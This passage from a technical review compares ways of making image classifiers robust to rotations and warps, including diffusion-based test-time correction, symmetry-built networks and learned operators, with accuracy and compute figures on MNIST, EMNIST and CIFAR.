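2. It perturbs that deformation in a few random ways, measures the energy of each resulting picture, and estimates which direction lowers the energy on average.
3. It moves in that direction and adds a little random noise.
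4. It repeats this for 50 steps while the perturbations and the noise shrink.
5. It does all this 64 times in parallel and classifies the result with the lowest energy.

Large perturbations at the start average over the small dips, so the early steps find the right region and the later ones refine the solution. When Kim and colleagues kept the noise constant instead of reducing it, accuracy fell from about 83% to 60%.

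They tested the method on MNIST digits with the ResNet-18 described earlier, which scored 99.4% on upright digits.

| Energy | Affine deformations | Perspective warps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5% | 88.0% |
| The classifier's own confidence | 82.6% | 89.8% |
| A separate model of upright digits | 97.0% | 97.4% |

The choice of energy matters more than the diffusion. An older gradient-based search using the same separate model scored 94.4% on affine deformations and 97.4% on perspective warps, so diffusion added 2.6 points in one test and nothing in the other. The separate model is a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, and it needs training on clean data first.

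The diffusion method needs a lot of computation. With the classifier's confidence as the energy, each picture needs 64 × 50 × 2 = 6,400 energy evaluations, and the 10,000 test digits took 37 minutes on one graphics processor, or about 0.2 seconds each. The search of Lindner and colleagues took around a millisecond per digit on different hardware. Cutting the steps to 10 and the perturbations to 1 reduces the diffusion method's computation tenfold but lowers its accuracy to 75.5%.

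In their main results table, Kim and colleagues report accuracy on upright digits only for the uncorrected network, so it is unclear how much accuracy the corrected network loses on them. Their digits also have wide black margins, which keep most of the content in the frame when the images are transformed, so photographs would be a harder test.

### Networks with built-in symmetry and learned operators

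Some networks are designed to treat chosen deformations alike, for example by applying every filter at several angles and pooling the responses. This works well when the design matches the deformation. In the tests of Lindner and colleagues, such a network scored 84.1% on clean EMNIST pictures and 83.9% on deformed ones, the best result among the methods that need retraining, all of which had trained on deformed pictures. A mismatch lowers accuracy, as with the quarter-turn network above. Training that network on small rotations raised its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 16.9% to 71.6%, still below that of the ordinary network that Yang and colleagues trained with a penalty. Dinh and Deny instead learn the symmetry from examples. They train an encoder so that turning a picture by 36 degrees has the same effect as applying a fixed matrix to its hidden activations. The program can apply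 that matrix five times even if training never went beyond two turns. At test time, it picks the number of turns that brings the activations closest to those of stored upright examples. Accuracy stayed nearly flat far outside the trained range, and also for most combinations of shifts. The method has been tested only on digits on checkerboards with a single-layer encoder, and nobody has yet shown that it scales to photographs.

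### How the options compare

The table lists what each approach requires and the best evidence for it. The figures come from different tests, so they show the rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank neighbouring rows.

| Approach | What one must know in advance | Effect on clean accuracy | Computing | Evidence on deformed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, dropout | Nothing | Usually small | Almost none | Not varied in the deformation tests of Verma and colleagues or Yang and colleagues |
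| Adversarial training on pixels | Nothing | −12 points on CIFAR-10 | Extra passes at every training step | No clear gain under rotation and shift |
| Manifold Mixup | Nothing | +1.5 to +5 points | Ordinary steps, often many passes through the data | +7 points on small rotations of CIFAR-100, +0.4 on Tiny-ImageNet |
| Random augmentation | Kind and range | −2.2 points on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Worst case on CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 58.3% |
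| Worst of 10, with penalty | Kind and range | −1.7 points on CIFAR-10, +0.7 on SVHN | Over 10 extra passes per picture in training | Worst case on CIFAR-10 from 9.5% to 77.5% |
| Evidence penalty of Jiao and colleagues | Kind | −0.1 to −0.3 points | Twice the training time | −0.2 to +0.9 points on ImageNet |
| Search with a gate | Kind and range | Large loss without the gate, mostly small with it | 17 to 60 passes per test picture | Rotated objects from 48.0% to 60.7%, without the gate |
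| Diffusion search | Kind | Unclear | Thousands of evaluations per test picture | MNIST digits only |
| Built-in symmetry | Exact kind | Up to 1.3 points better on CIFAR-10 | A new network and full training | Strong if the design fits, weak otherwise |
| Learned operators | Labelled examples of the deformation | Unclear | A small search per test picture | Digits only |

When the deformation is known and the network can be retrained, augmentation with a consistency penalty has the strongest evidence. Lindner and colleagues found an alternative to correcting pictures for cases where the original classifier must stay unchanged. On EMNIST, they kept the original classifier for familiar-looking pictures and sent the rest to a second classifier trained on deformed ones. This beat a gated correction that relied on a specially trained score, and it leaves the original classifier's answers on most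 upright pictures unchanged.
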